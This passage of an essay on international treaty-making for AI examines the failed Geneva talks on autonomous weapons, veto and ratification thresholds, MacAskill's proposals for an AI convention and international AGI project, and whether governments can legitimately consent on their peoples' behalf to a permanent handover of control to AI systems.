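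Most governments wanted new law on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states had pushed for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Jurist reports that during the conference the same group counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

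Russia opposed any negotiations on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. According to press reports cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the other delegations continued in informal meetings to get around Russia's veto. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations.

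The United States opposed binding rules. It proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines and largely preferred to let each state set its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Russia's open refusal may have spared some of these governments from having to use their own vetoes.

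Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters' text shrank over the week.

| Stage of the talks | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
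| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |
| Adopted before dawn on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A group of government experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, but states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The new mandate still goes further than the group's previous one, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). The Swiss government called the new mandate a significant step forward. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty accepted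 the mandate because they feared going home with nothing.

Russia and the United States seem mainly to be protecting an advantage. Both are among the leading developers of AI weapons, and ABC News reports that both want more freedom to build them. Their legal argument could still be sincere, since existing law does forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon.

The Russian veto is hard to defend because Russia did not need it to avoid new obligations. Each protocol to the convention binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Instead it stopped them from writing rules for themselves in that forum. They can negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but the military powers may not join. The United States still hasn't joined the landmine treaty.

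The non-binding norms Guzman prefers would not have solved this. In Geneva even a voluntary text needed consensus, and one of the main opponents of a treaty wanted optional guidelines. Guzman's proposal works only if an organisation can issue standards over a member's objection and enough governments are willing to press that member to follow them.

### Is refusing a handover obstruction?

One way to judge a lone refusal is to ask whether the others could have gone ahead without involving the objector. In Geneva they could have, which is why the Russian veto looks like obstruction. Rhode Island's case is less clear. Its neighbours could have exempted it from the duty, but importers would then have landed goods there and smuggled them overland. The other states therefore needed Rhode Island to cooperate, not just to let them proceed.

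Suppose 192 states want to hand final control to AI systems and one refuses. The 192 offer to leave it out, with its own government and laws. If they could guarantee this and it still vetoed the treaty, it would be dictating how other people may live. But no human institution could hold the AI systems around it to that promise. The objector is therefore defending itself by refusing, because it would lose control of its own future along with everyone else.

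The refusal also leaves the other states roughly where they were. Rhode Island refused a plan to pay for a war it had shared in, but no state owes the others a debt that it could repay by giving up control of its future.

Supporters of handover would object that Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, could bind eight billion with its veto. If AI rule really would end war, the delay might lead to far more deaths than Tuvalu has inhabitants. This is the hardest case for defenders of a veto. They can reply that the veto would delay only those benefits that depend on a surrender nobody could undo, but saying that every state is equal doesn't answer the objection.

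The objector might also have bad motives. A dictator might refuse because AI rule would end his own, and he would be a poor spokesman for the people he had silenced. But if he ratified, they would still lose the chance to remove him one day and govern themselves. Other states could reasonably distrust his speech about sovereignty without concluding that they may ignore his country's refusal.

### Paying or threatening the last state

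Once 192 states had ratified a handover, its sponsors would be under great pressure to get the last ratification, and they might offer the holdout money. Such payments are unobjectionable in most treaties, and Guzman regards them as the normal way to turn a good proposal into one that everyone can accept. But in a handover the whole country would lose its self-government, while the money would go to whoever was in office.

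Paying off the last objector also loses information. Its scientists may have found a flaw in the AI systems that the other governments missed. If it signs for $10 billion, the sponsors learn that its ministers wanted the money more than they feared the flaw, but not whether the flaw exists.

Threats undermine unanimity more directly. Unanimity was supposed to ensure that no government could say the others had imposed the handover on it. If 192 states get the last one's signature by threatening to cut off its food imports, they have imposed the handover by majority rule and called it unanimous. It would be more honest to proceed openly with 192 ratifications, as the Americans did with nine for their Constitution, because people could then argue about whether 192 was enough.

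Pressure on a single state can cast doubt on dozens of other ratifications that nobody paid for or forced. A government that expects the others to punish any refusal has little reason to refuse, and one that has watched an objector lose its trade will probably ratify quietly. No one could then tell which states had ratified out of fear.

Drafters could make bribery harder by requiring that any payment offered to one state go to all of them. In the earlier example, a demand for $10 billion would cost $1.93 trillion, while the whole treaty was worth only $100 billion. States could still negotiate changes to the text, because every state would get the improved version. But sponsors could no longer compensate a country with unusually large losses, so some good treaties would fail. That would be a serious defect in a fisheries agreement, but it matters less for a handover, where money could not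 make up for the main loss. No comparable rule would stop threats, because a government that wants to punish a holdout can cut aid or close a market and give another reason.

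## Ratification rules short of unanimity, in existing treaties and AI proposals

Diplomats rarely write treaties that require every state to ratify, so they rarely have to pay or threaten the last holdout. The rules they use instead differ in which states can block a treaty and in what happens to a state that refuses to ratify.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can block | Does it bind states that refuse? |
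|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the UN Charter (1945) | Votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Any permanent member, or any 65 of the 193 members | Yes, every UN member |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | Any of the three named states | No |
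| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Any of the 44 | No |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties that produce 55 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions | Any group with more than 45 per cent of emissions | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Ratification by any 50 states | No single state | No |

The Charter rule applies to amending a treaty that states have already joined, while the others apply to bringing a new treaty into force. The nine-state rule for the American Constitution resembles the 2017 treaty's simple count of states, and the Montreal Protocol's consumption threshold resembles the Paris rule.

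### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, and close to 180 states have ratified it. It is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

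The 44 states had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so any of them might one day have been able to build a bomb. A government that gives up testing wants to know that its rivals have given it up too, and Britain, China and Russia insisted that India be on the list. India complained that the clause was meant to pressure it into joining, and blocked consensus in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

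The clause was meant to reassure each state that the others would join, but it now gives several of them a reason to wait. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and few observers expect China to ratify before the United States does, or Pakistan before India. The states that have ratified may meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot change the rule or remove a state from the list, because the treaty allows amendments only after it enters into force.

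The treaty has done some good anyway. Its monitoring stations are running, and between 1999 and 2024 only North Korea announced nuclear tests. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, avoided this problem. It would take full effect only once every state in the region had ratified it and several other conditions had been met, but it let any state waive those conditions and accept the ban immediately. Most did, so the ban had been in force among them for decades when Cuba became the last to ratify in 2002.

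### Outvoted under Article 108

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter (*Chapter XVIII*), an amendment that meets the conditions in the table comes into force "for all Members of the United Nations", including members that voted against it and never ratified it.

In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* explains that a Council decision now needed nine votes instead of seven. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61*, the new rules applied from 31 August 1965 to every member, whether or not its parliament had approved them.

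A state that voted against an amendment has few options. The UN Charter has no clause on leaving, but delegates at the founding conference in San Francisco recorded their view that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights and obligations in a way it could not accept. They evidently saw that agreeing to an amendment procedure in 1945 did not mean agreeing to every amendment it might produce. Leaving the UN over the size of the Security Council would be foolish, but it would be a real choice. If an amendment gave AI systems permanent control over war and resources, a state that left would still have to live among those systems.

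Article 108 also protects some states much better than others. Each of the five permanent members can block an amendment, but any of the other 188 members can be outvoted. Because small states count as much as large ones, the five permanent members and the 124 least populous states could pass an amendment even if governments representing roughly two thirds of the world's people opposed it.

### Fifty-five states and 55 per cent

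The Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after delegates adopted it. By the figures used for the ratification threshold, China produced about 20 per cent of emissions and the United States about 18 per cent. Neither could have blocked the agreement alone, but they could have blocked it together with Russia.

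Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, had a similar rule that counted only industrialised countries' emissions. The United States, with about 36 per cent of these, refused to ratify. Russia, with about 17 per cent, could then decide whether the protocol took effect. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

In general, if a treaty requires states with a share *t* of some total, a state with a share *s* can block it alone when

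*s* > 1 − *t*

A 55 per cent threshold gives a veto to any state with more than 45 per cent of the total. No state has that large a share of emissions. Advanced AI chips are far more concentrated, so the same threshold for chips could give one country a veto without the treaty naming it.

The Paris Agreement also came into force quickly because it required little of governments. They choose their own targets, and the treaty has no penalty for missing them. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement has continued without it.

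### MacAskill's one-month convention

Some of the most detailed AI proposals give a few governments most of the power. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published one through Forethought, describing it as work in progress. It concerns an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological development as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, perhaps within months.

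Under the plan, this period starts when AI crosses a set threshold. A panel of leading experts would decide when that had happened, using benchmarks of AI ability, investment and economic growth as guidelines. MacAskill wants the period to start early enough that AI systems do not yet pose a serious risk of takeover and no country is far stronger than the rest. Other governments could then still put pressure on the leading country, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment. He also wants it to start late enough that politicians can see what is happening and AI systems can help them deliberate.

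The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month once the panel had decided. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing the files that make up an AI model. MacAskill names the United States, China and some European countries as the ones that matter most.

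Delegates from other countries would provide "input", but MacAskill concedes that, for political feasibility, it is "probably still the US calling the shots". He compares the arrangement to the founding of the UN, whose charter he describes as almost entirely an American text. Most countries could meet the condition for attending fairly easily, because they have no frontier AI to pause, but attending would not give them a vote.

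MacAskill considers whether the United States would agree to pause when it could gain more by racing ahead. He argues that a pause would reduce the risk of theft, interrupted chip supplies and a pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders may fear an upheaval that could remove them. AI researchers could add pressure by forming a union whose members would stop work if the government broke its promise. In response to the concern that the treaties would do little to constrain the United States once it had overwhelming power, he suggests that it might keep them anyway, or that they could require further development to take place in an international project.

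The first of these answers relies on American goodwill. The second is better, but it would have to be in place before the pause ended. Even the Paris Agreement, which was unusually fast, took effect nearly eleven months after its text was final. Delegates might draft a dozen treaties in a month, but few parliaments could ratify them that quickly. MacAskill allows that the convention could be extended, and that governments could do much of the drafting beforehand. Without either step, the states whose consent the treaties needed would still be considering them after the race had resumed.

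### A project with nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also by MacAskill, proposes a design for the international project. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a small group of countries founded in 1964 and others joined later.

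The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would invite every other country to join, including China. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. A country that stayed out but stopped training them would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would exclude from AI-related trade any country that kept training such models.

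Votes would follow investment:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent |
| All countries in good standing | 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 per cent |

The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity from the share reserved for all countries, though it could buy more.

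The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' separate approval and requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies may buy equity but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. It could make every major decision by itself, including amending the treaty.

Other safeguards do not depend on votes. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of an encrypted copy of the AI models, which would work only if two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. In Forethought's notes to the proposal, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the shutdown switches and says he has become more hesitant about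 the whole idea, partly because companies may have commercial reasons to make AI safe.

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is more feasible than UN control, would concede less to authoritarian governments, and could not be paralysed by the Security Council. He grants that it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a war. The proposal describes its list of founders as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

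Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more philosophical defence. It argues that if progress is fast enough, the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, so the greatest danger is that one person ends up controlling it. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, whereas moving from a coalition of democracies to all eight billion people multiplies it by only about ten. It adds that most beings who matter morally will live in the future, and neither arrangement represents them. The paper also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

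These are good reasons to prefer a coalition to a dictator, but the arithmetic is a much weaker defence of leaving out everyone else. The nine founders have about 760 million people, so more than nine in ten people worldwide would live under a government they had no part in founding. Multiplication may be a sensible way to measure how many moral views a government includes, but a person without a say loses just as much when many others have one. Applied to states, the same reasoning would make the 193rd state's consent almost worthless, although that state has as much to lose as the first.

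*AGI and World Government* is more persuasive in proposing a temporary arrangement. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat shows that this can work, since the United States held a majority of votes under the interim agreement and gave it up in the permanent one. But AGI might enable one member to dominate the others before they met to renegotiate, which communications satellites did not.

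### Calls from Paris and Bridgetown

Governments have so far committed themselves to much less than this. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission, says that AI must stay under human control. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This resembles MacAskill's trigger, except that an international body would call the meeting. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

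Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down models within their control.

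A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine endorsing countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as endorsers, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Joining is easy because signing creates no treaty obligations and requires no parliamentary ratification. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The wording is not quite settled either, since the French and Dutch governments' versions list verification among the matters needing urgent results and the Canadian version does not. Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept the principles before they can sell in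 a market, which would add some of the pressure that the Montreal Protocol got from its trade rules.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a broader framework, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold them to that deadline.

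Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He has a point about participation, since 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica. But inviting every state does not mean requiring every state to agree, and neither his call nor the Paris Call makes universal ratification a condition. Both are meant to keep AI under control, so they might lead to a prohibition treaty, but neither offers a procedure for authorising a handover.

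### A threshold for a ban

A ban on dangerous AI has to bind the few countries that could build it, and requiring a set number of ratifications does not ensure that. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 after fifty countries had ratified it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Ratification by two-thirds of UN members could be just as ineffective if the remaining third included the countries with the chips needed to build dangerous AI. Article 108 of the UN Charter solves this by requiring the five permanent members of the Security Council to ratify, but several of them are competing to build the strongest AI.

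If a treaty lists the states that must ratify it, it may give a veto to a state that could not undermine it by staying out. The Test Ban Treaty's list let Egypt keep the ban from taking effect, even though Egypt had never tested a nuclear weapon. A threshold based on chips would be better. If an AI ban took effect once countries holding, say, three quarters of the most advanced chips had ratified it, a country with more than a quarter could block it. But that country could make the ban nearly useless by staying out anyway, so the rule would give it little extra power. The percentage would need regular revision as chips improved and spread.

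Some governments may want to stop developing advanced AI before their rivals do, and a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco would let them. Others could join later, as countries did with the Montreal Protocol. Such a coalition seems adequate for a ban, as long as it includes the leading developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the most advanced AI, has drafted a similar agreement, led by the United States and China.

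### A threshold for an irreversible handover

A ratification threshold based on chips is poorly suited to a permanent handover because it would give the countries with the most chips the most influence over the systems' design, although those with the fewest would depend most on the result. Requiring ratification by a list of powerful states has the same defect. A coalition that others may join later is also unsuitable, because the AI systems would already be in charge by the time they joined.

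A supermajority has a stronger case. If nine tenths of UN members had to ratify, 174 states could approve a handover and twenty could block it. No single dictator could stop it, so bribing or threatening the last objector would be pointless. But the people of up to nineteen states would permanently lose control of their future without their governments' agreement, and they would have nowhere to go.

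The 174 states could instead settle for revocable delegation within their own countries, without overriding anyone. A supermajority may be a reasonable way to run such an arrangement, since a state that disliked a decision could leave. The objectors' refusal would then deprive the others mainly of permanence and any benefits that depended on it. It seems fair to accept that loss rather than impose an irreversible choice on nineteen peoples, so among these rules only unanimity is strict enough for a permanent handover.

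The two treaties should therefore have different thresholds, but one organisation might perform the functions of both. MacAskill's project would forbid its members to train frontier models elsewhere and would also build superintelligence itself. Nine founders might be enough to justify the ban, because restraining their own companies makes other countries safer, but they are far too few to justify building superintelligence if the systems they build end up governing everyone. A handover might not need its own treaty, since the project's board could change whom the AI obeys by the same vote it uses for other major decisions.

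The founding treaty could deny the board that power and require every state to ratify any decision to make the systems' authority permanent. Lifting the ban on less drastic development could require only a supermajority, or the "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public petition, calls for. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, so a unanimity clause would fit the project's aims. The treaty would have to include the clause before the project built AGI, while other governments could still refuse to supply the chips.

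## The gap between consent of states and consent of peoples

A rule requiring every state to ratify a handover protects governments from one another, but it protects people only as far as their governments act for them. When a foreign minister ratifies a treaty for 50 million people, most of them have probably never heard of it, so their consent has to be indirect.

In a democracy, popular consent to a treaty depends on several steps, any of which can fail. People vote, the votes produce a government, the government decides to support the treaty, a domestic procedure approves it, and an official deposits a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

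### From a vote to a treaty

Suppose a party wins 51 per cent of the votes on a turnout of 60 per cent. The share of the electorate that voted for it is

0.51 × 0.60 = 0.306

or about 31 per cent. If three in ten residents are children or foreigners without a vote, the party has the votes of about 21 per cent of the people its treaties will affect.

Real governments often have less support than this. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons with 34 per cent of the votes, on a turnout of about 60 per cent, so roughly one registered voter in five chose it. A British government can also ratify most treaties without winning a vote in Parliament, as long as it publishes the text and neither house objects within 21 sitting days.

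Someone may vote for a party because of its policy on hospitals and dislike its foreign policy, while an opposition supporter may favour the treaty, so public support could be higher or lower than the 31 per cent. But the figure does mean that every state could ratify a handover even though most people had endorsed neither the handover nor the government that agreed to it.

The European Union's Treaty of Lisbon comes close to an example of this. In 2005 about 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. Lisbon kept most of its substance, but both governments sought approval from their parliaments instead of holding referendums. Only Ireland held one. Irish voters rejected the treaty in June 2008 and approved it sixteen months later, after receiving some assurances, and by the end of 2009 all 27 member states had ratified it. The French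 president, Nicolas Sarkozy, could fairly answer that he had promised before his election to send a new treaty to parliament. Even so, the 27 ratifications gave no sign that French and Dutch voters had rejected much the same proposal.

### A senate and a king

The domestic procedure is supposed to block treaties that a government should not have agreed to. The United States requires approval by two thirds of the senators present, a rule that is among the strictest and has kept the country out of several treaties that most countries joined. But each state has two senators whatever its population, so senators from the 34 least populous states could approve a treaty while representing only about a third of Americans. Presidents can also avoid the Senate by treating a commitment as an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement in 2016.

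In Saudi Arabia, the king approves treaties by royal decree. A consultative council may discuss them first, but the king appoints its members. Neither Saudi citizens nor the foreigners who make up about four in ten residents can remove him by vote.

International law gives a treaty ratification the same weight whether or not the state's people approved it. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for the state without proving that anyone at home approved. When officials accept a treaty in breach of their state's own law, the state can escape it only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance.

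In 1975 Nigeria's unelected military ruler, Yakubu Gowon, signed a declaration with Cameroon's president about their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was not binding because Gowon had needed the approval of the Supreme Military Council, which was also unelected, and never got it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that the declaration was binding, partly because states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional rules.

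The rule makes sense for boundaries, since a country could otherwise disown any agreement by finding a flaw in its own approval process. For a handover, drafters could reverse the rule and require each state to prove that its legislature or voters had approved the treaty before its ratification counted. But that would only verify formal approval, because nearly every autocracy has a legislature that can be relied on to approve the treaty.

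### How many people choose their government

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) classifies 179 countries and territories by type of government at the end of 2025. The V-Dem Institute, which publishes the report, combines the judgements of thousands of country experts. In its terms, an electoral autocracy holds elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic, while a closed autocracy does not let voters choose between parties for control of the government. A liberal democracy has free and fair elections, and its courts, legislature and civil liberties are strong enough to restrain the winners.

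| Kind of government | Countries | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 billion | 7 per cent |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 billion | 19 per cent |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 3.8 billion | 46 per cent |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 billion | 28 per cent |

About 74 per cent of people therefore live in autocracies, up from half in 2005. Suppose that every democracy had the election result in the earlier example, and that only votes cast in democracies count as a free choice of government. If voters make up the same share of the population everywhere, all the world's governments together would have the freely given votes of about 8 per cent of its electorate:

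0.26 × 0.306 ≈ 0.08

The autocratic share of humanity depends heavily on how India is classified. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, but its elections are still competitive, and the ruling party lost its majority in the lower house in 2024. Counting India as a democracy would lower the share to about 57 per cent. Nord and colleagues also treat 21 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. On any of these counts, universal ratification would include dozens of governments that their people could not freely have replaced.

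The figures also change faster than treaties do. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion, according to Our World in Data. A country might sign a handover treaty as a democracy and no longer be one when it ratifies. Anyone relying on the Senate should also worry that legislatures can weaken without disappearing. Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints on the American president fell by a third on the institute's scale in 2025, to their lowest level in more than a century.

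State consent also counts each state equally, whatever its population. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu, the least populous UN member, about ten thousand, so India's signature represents roughly 140,000 times as many people as Tuvalu's. Posner (2006), in *International Law*, reports the view that giving each state one vote is undemocratic for this reason, and that votes should be allocated by population. The objection has less force under unanimity, because Tuvalu cannot outvote India. But Uttar Pradesh, an Indian state with more than 200 million people, would have no veto, and India could ratify even if most people there opposed a handover.

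### When a government's consent should count

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has tried to defend state consent on democratic grounds. *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (Christiano 2015) begins with states because ordinary people can hold international bodies to account, and have a say in international law, only through their governments.

This defence requires that the consenting states be highly representative of their people and negotiate as equals, without force, fraud or pressure from great differences in wealth or military power. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), Christiano adds that fair bargaining power would be equal or follow population and what each side has at stake. He concedes that nobody can fully achieve this while states are so unequal in wealth, though poor countries can improve their position by forming coalitions,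 much as workers do in trade unions.

Very few of the 193 ratifications would meet those conditions today. A permanent handover would also remove Christiano's reason for valuing state consent. He trusts governments to act for people because people can hold them to account, and a government that ratified the handover would be using that trust to put power where nobody could hold it to account again.

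Christiano limits states' right to refuse. He thinks every state must help pursue certain global aims, including keeping peace, preventing the worst human rights abuses, relieving severe poverty and avoiding environmental catastrophe. A state may reject a particular scheme for pursuing them if it does so in good faith, on a point about which reasonable people disagree, and offers a workable alternative. If it refuses because it wants to free-ride on other countries' efforts, or relies on beliefs that nearly all informed scientists reject, others may pressure it and perhaps even coerce it.

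Reasonable people disagree about whether AI rule would be the best way to achieve all of these aims, and a state that refuses handover could propose using AI systems that people can still overrule instead. Christiano's test, like Pavel's argument, gives much less protection to a state that refuses a ban on dangerous AI.

Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, doubts that national democracies can do what Christiano asks of them, because their institutions favour their own citizens. Christiano agrees that rich democracies have behaved badly towards poor countries but denies that they have to. He points to Americans who protested against the Vietnam War partly out of concern for the Vietnamese. Álvarez's doubt is serious for a decision to hand the future to AI, because the few governments with the most advanced AI answer to voters who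 may expect to gain more from it than people elsewhere.

Allen Buchanan is much more critical of state consent. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), he and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue against the view that an international institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal steps. They argue that many states are undemocratic, systematically violate their citizens' rights, and are illegitimate for that reason. Such a state's consent cannot make an institution legitimate because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". If they are right, a dictator's ratification adds nothing to a treaty's moral authority, however useful it may be in practice.

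Buchanan and Keohane find the consent of democracies more convincing but still insufficient. A weak democracy may have no workable alternative to joining an institution like the WTO. The longer the chain of officials between voters and a decision, the less the voters control it, until their control is merely nominal. Many of the people affected also do not live in democracies. Buchanan and Keohane's proposed standard normally requires the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights. It also requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice and that it be able to revise its goals under outside criticism. They suggest that states might renew their consent from time to time by reaffirming the treaty, but this would be meaningless if the treaty had already handed control to AI permanently.

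They also reject requiring every state's consent as a way to protect the weak, since this would let tyrannies veto the legitimacy of valuable institutions. That is a good objection to requiring unanimity for a trade body or a criminal court. It applies poorly to a handover to AI, because ignoring the autocracies would leave six billion people without even a bad representative.

In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1999) avoids the difficulty by basing international justice on the agreement of peoples rather than states. A liberal people has a reasonably just constitutional democracy under its own electoral control, citizens who feel some attachment to one another, and a willingness to offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them. Its government does not pursue "its own bureaucratic ambitions" or serve large private fortunes and companies that hide their influence from the public. Rawls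 extends the agreement to what he calls decent peoples, who lack full democracy but respect basic human rights and give their members a real hearing.

He then asks what the representatives of these peoples would agree to if none of them knew how large, populous or strong their people was. Each would want to protect its people's independence, free institutions and self-respect. Such a representative seems unlikely to accept permanent AI rule, because she would not know whether she represented the country that built the systems or one that was never consulted about their design.

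By this test, a government that ratified because AI companies had quietly captured its ministries would not be speaking for its people, even if it had won a fair election. The test's weakness is that Rawls describes well-ordered societies, while a treaty has to deal with existing governments. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, calls Rawls's principles "rules for a vanished Westphalian world". "Westphalian" refers to the seventeenth-century settlement often credited with founding the system of sovereign states. One of Buchanan's objections is that many countries contain several peoples, often at odds with one another, so knowing what a state wants may not tell us what any of its peoples want.

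### Seizing the power to sign

Someone who buys stolen goods from a thief does not own them. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (2007), the philosopher Thomas Pogge contrasts this with buying a country's oil from a group that has overpowered its elected government. That buyer becomes the legal owner, and courts and police in every other country will protect the purchase. Pogge calls the group's legal power to sell the oil the resource privilege. In a 2006 talk, *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, he said that rulers who take a country by force can also borrow money that its people must repay, buy arms and make treaties in its name.

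*Achieving Democracy* (2012) argues that the resource and borrowing privileges make coups much more attractive, especially in countries with valuable resources, because whoever captures the capital acquires something to sell. A treaty that needed all 193 ratifications would give every government something new to sell. To officers planning a coup in a poor country, its ratification might be worth more than its mines. They would only have to hold power long enough to ratify, because no later government could take the ratification back.

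Pogge proposes that a young democracy write into its constitution that it will not repay loans made to any future ruler who takes power unconstitutionally, so that banks stop lending to such rulers. A country could partly protect itself in a similar way by declaring now that no unelected government may ratify a handover on its behalf, and notifying every other state. Nigeria lost its case partly because other states could not be expected to know its internal rules. States that had been notified could not use that excuse. But a declaration would do little for countries already under unelected governments, which have no reason to make one.

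Sometimes there is no agreement on who may sign for a country. After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, the UN left the ousted government's ambassador in the country's seat. After the Taliban took Kabul that August, a diplomat appointed by the fallen republic kept Afghanistan's seat. Both countries were therefore represented at the UN by diplomats with almost no power at home, rather than by the rulers who controlled the territory. Together the two countries have close to 100 million people. A treaty requiring universal ratification would need a signature from both, and a signature from either rival government would be open to challenge.

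### People whom no state speaks for

Other people live outside the 193 UN member states. Taiwan has 23 million people, holds free elections and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but is not a UN member. China would presumably claim that its ratification covered Taiwan, although Taiwanese voters have no say in choosing China's government. Kosovo is not a member either, and Palestine and the Holy See are only observers.

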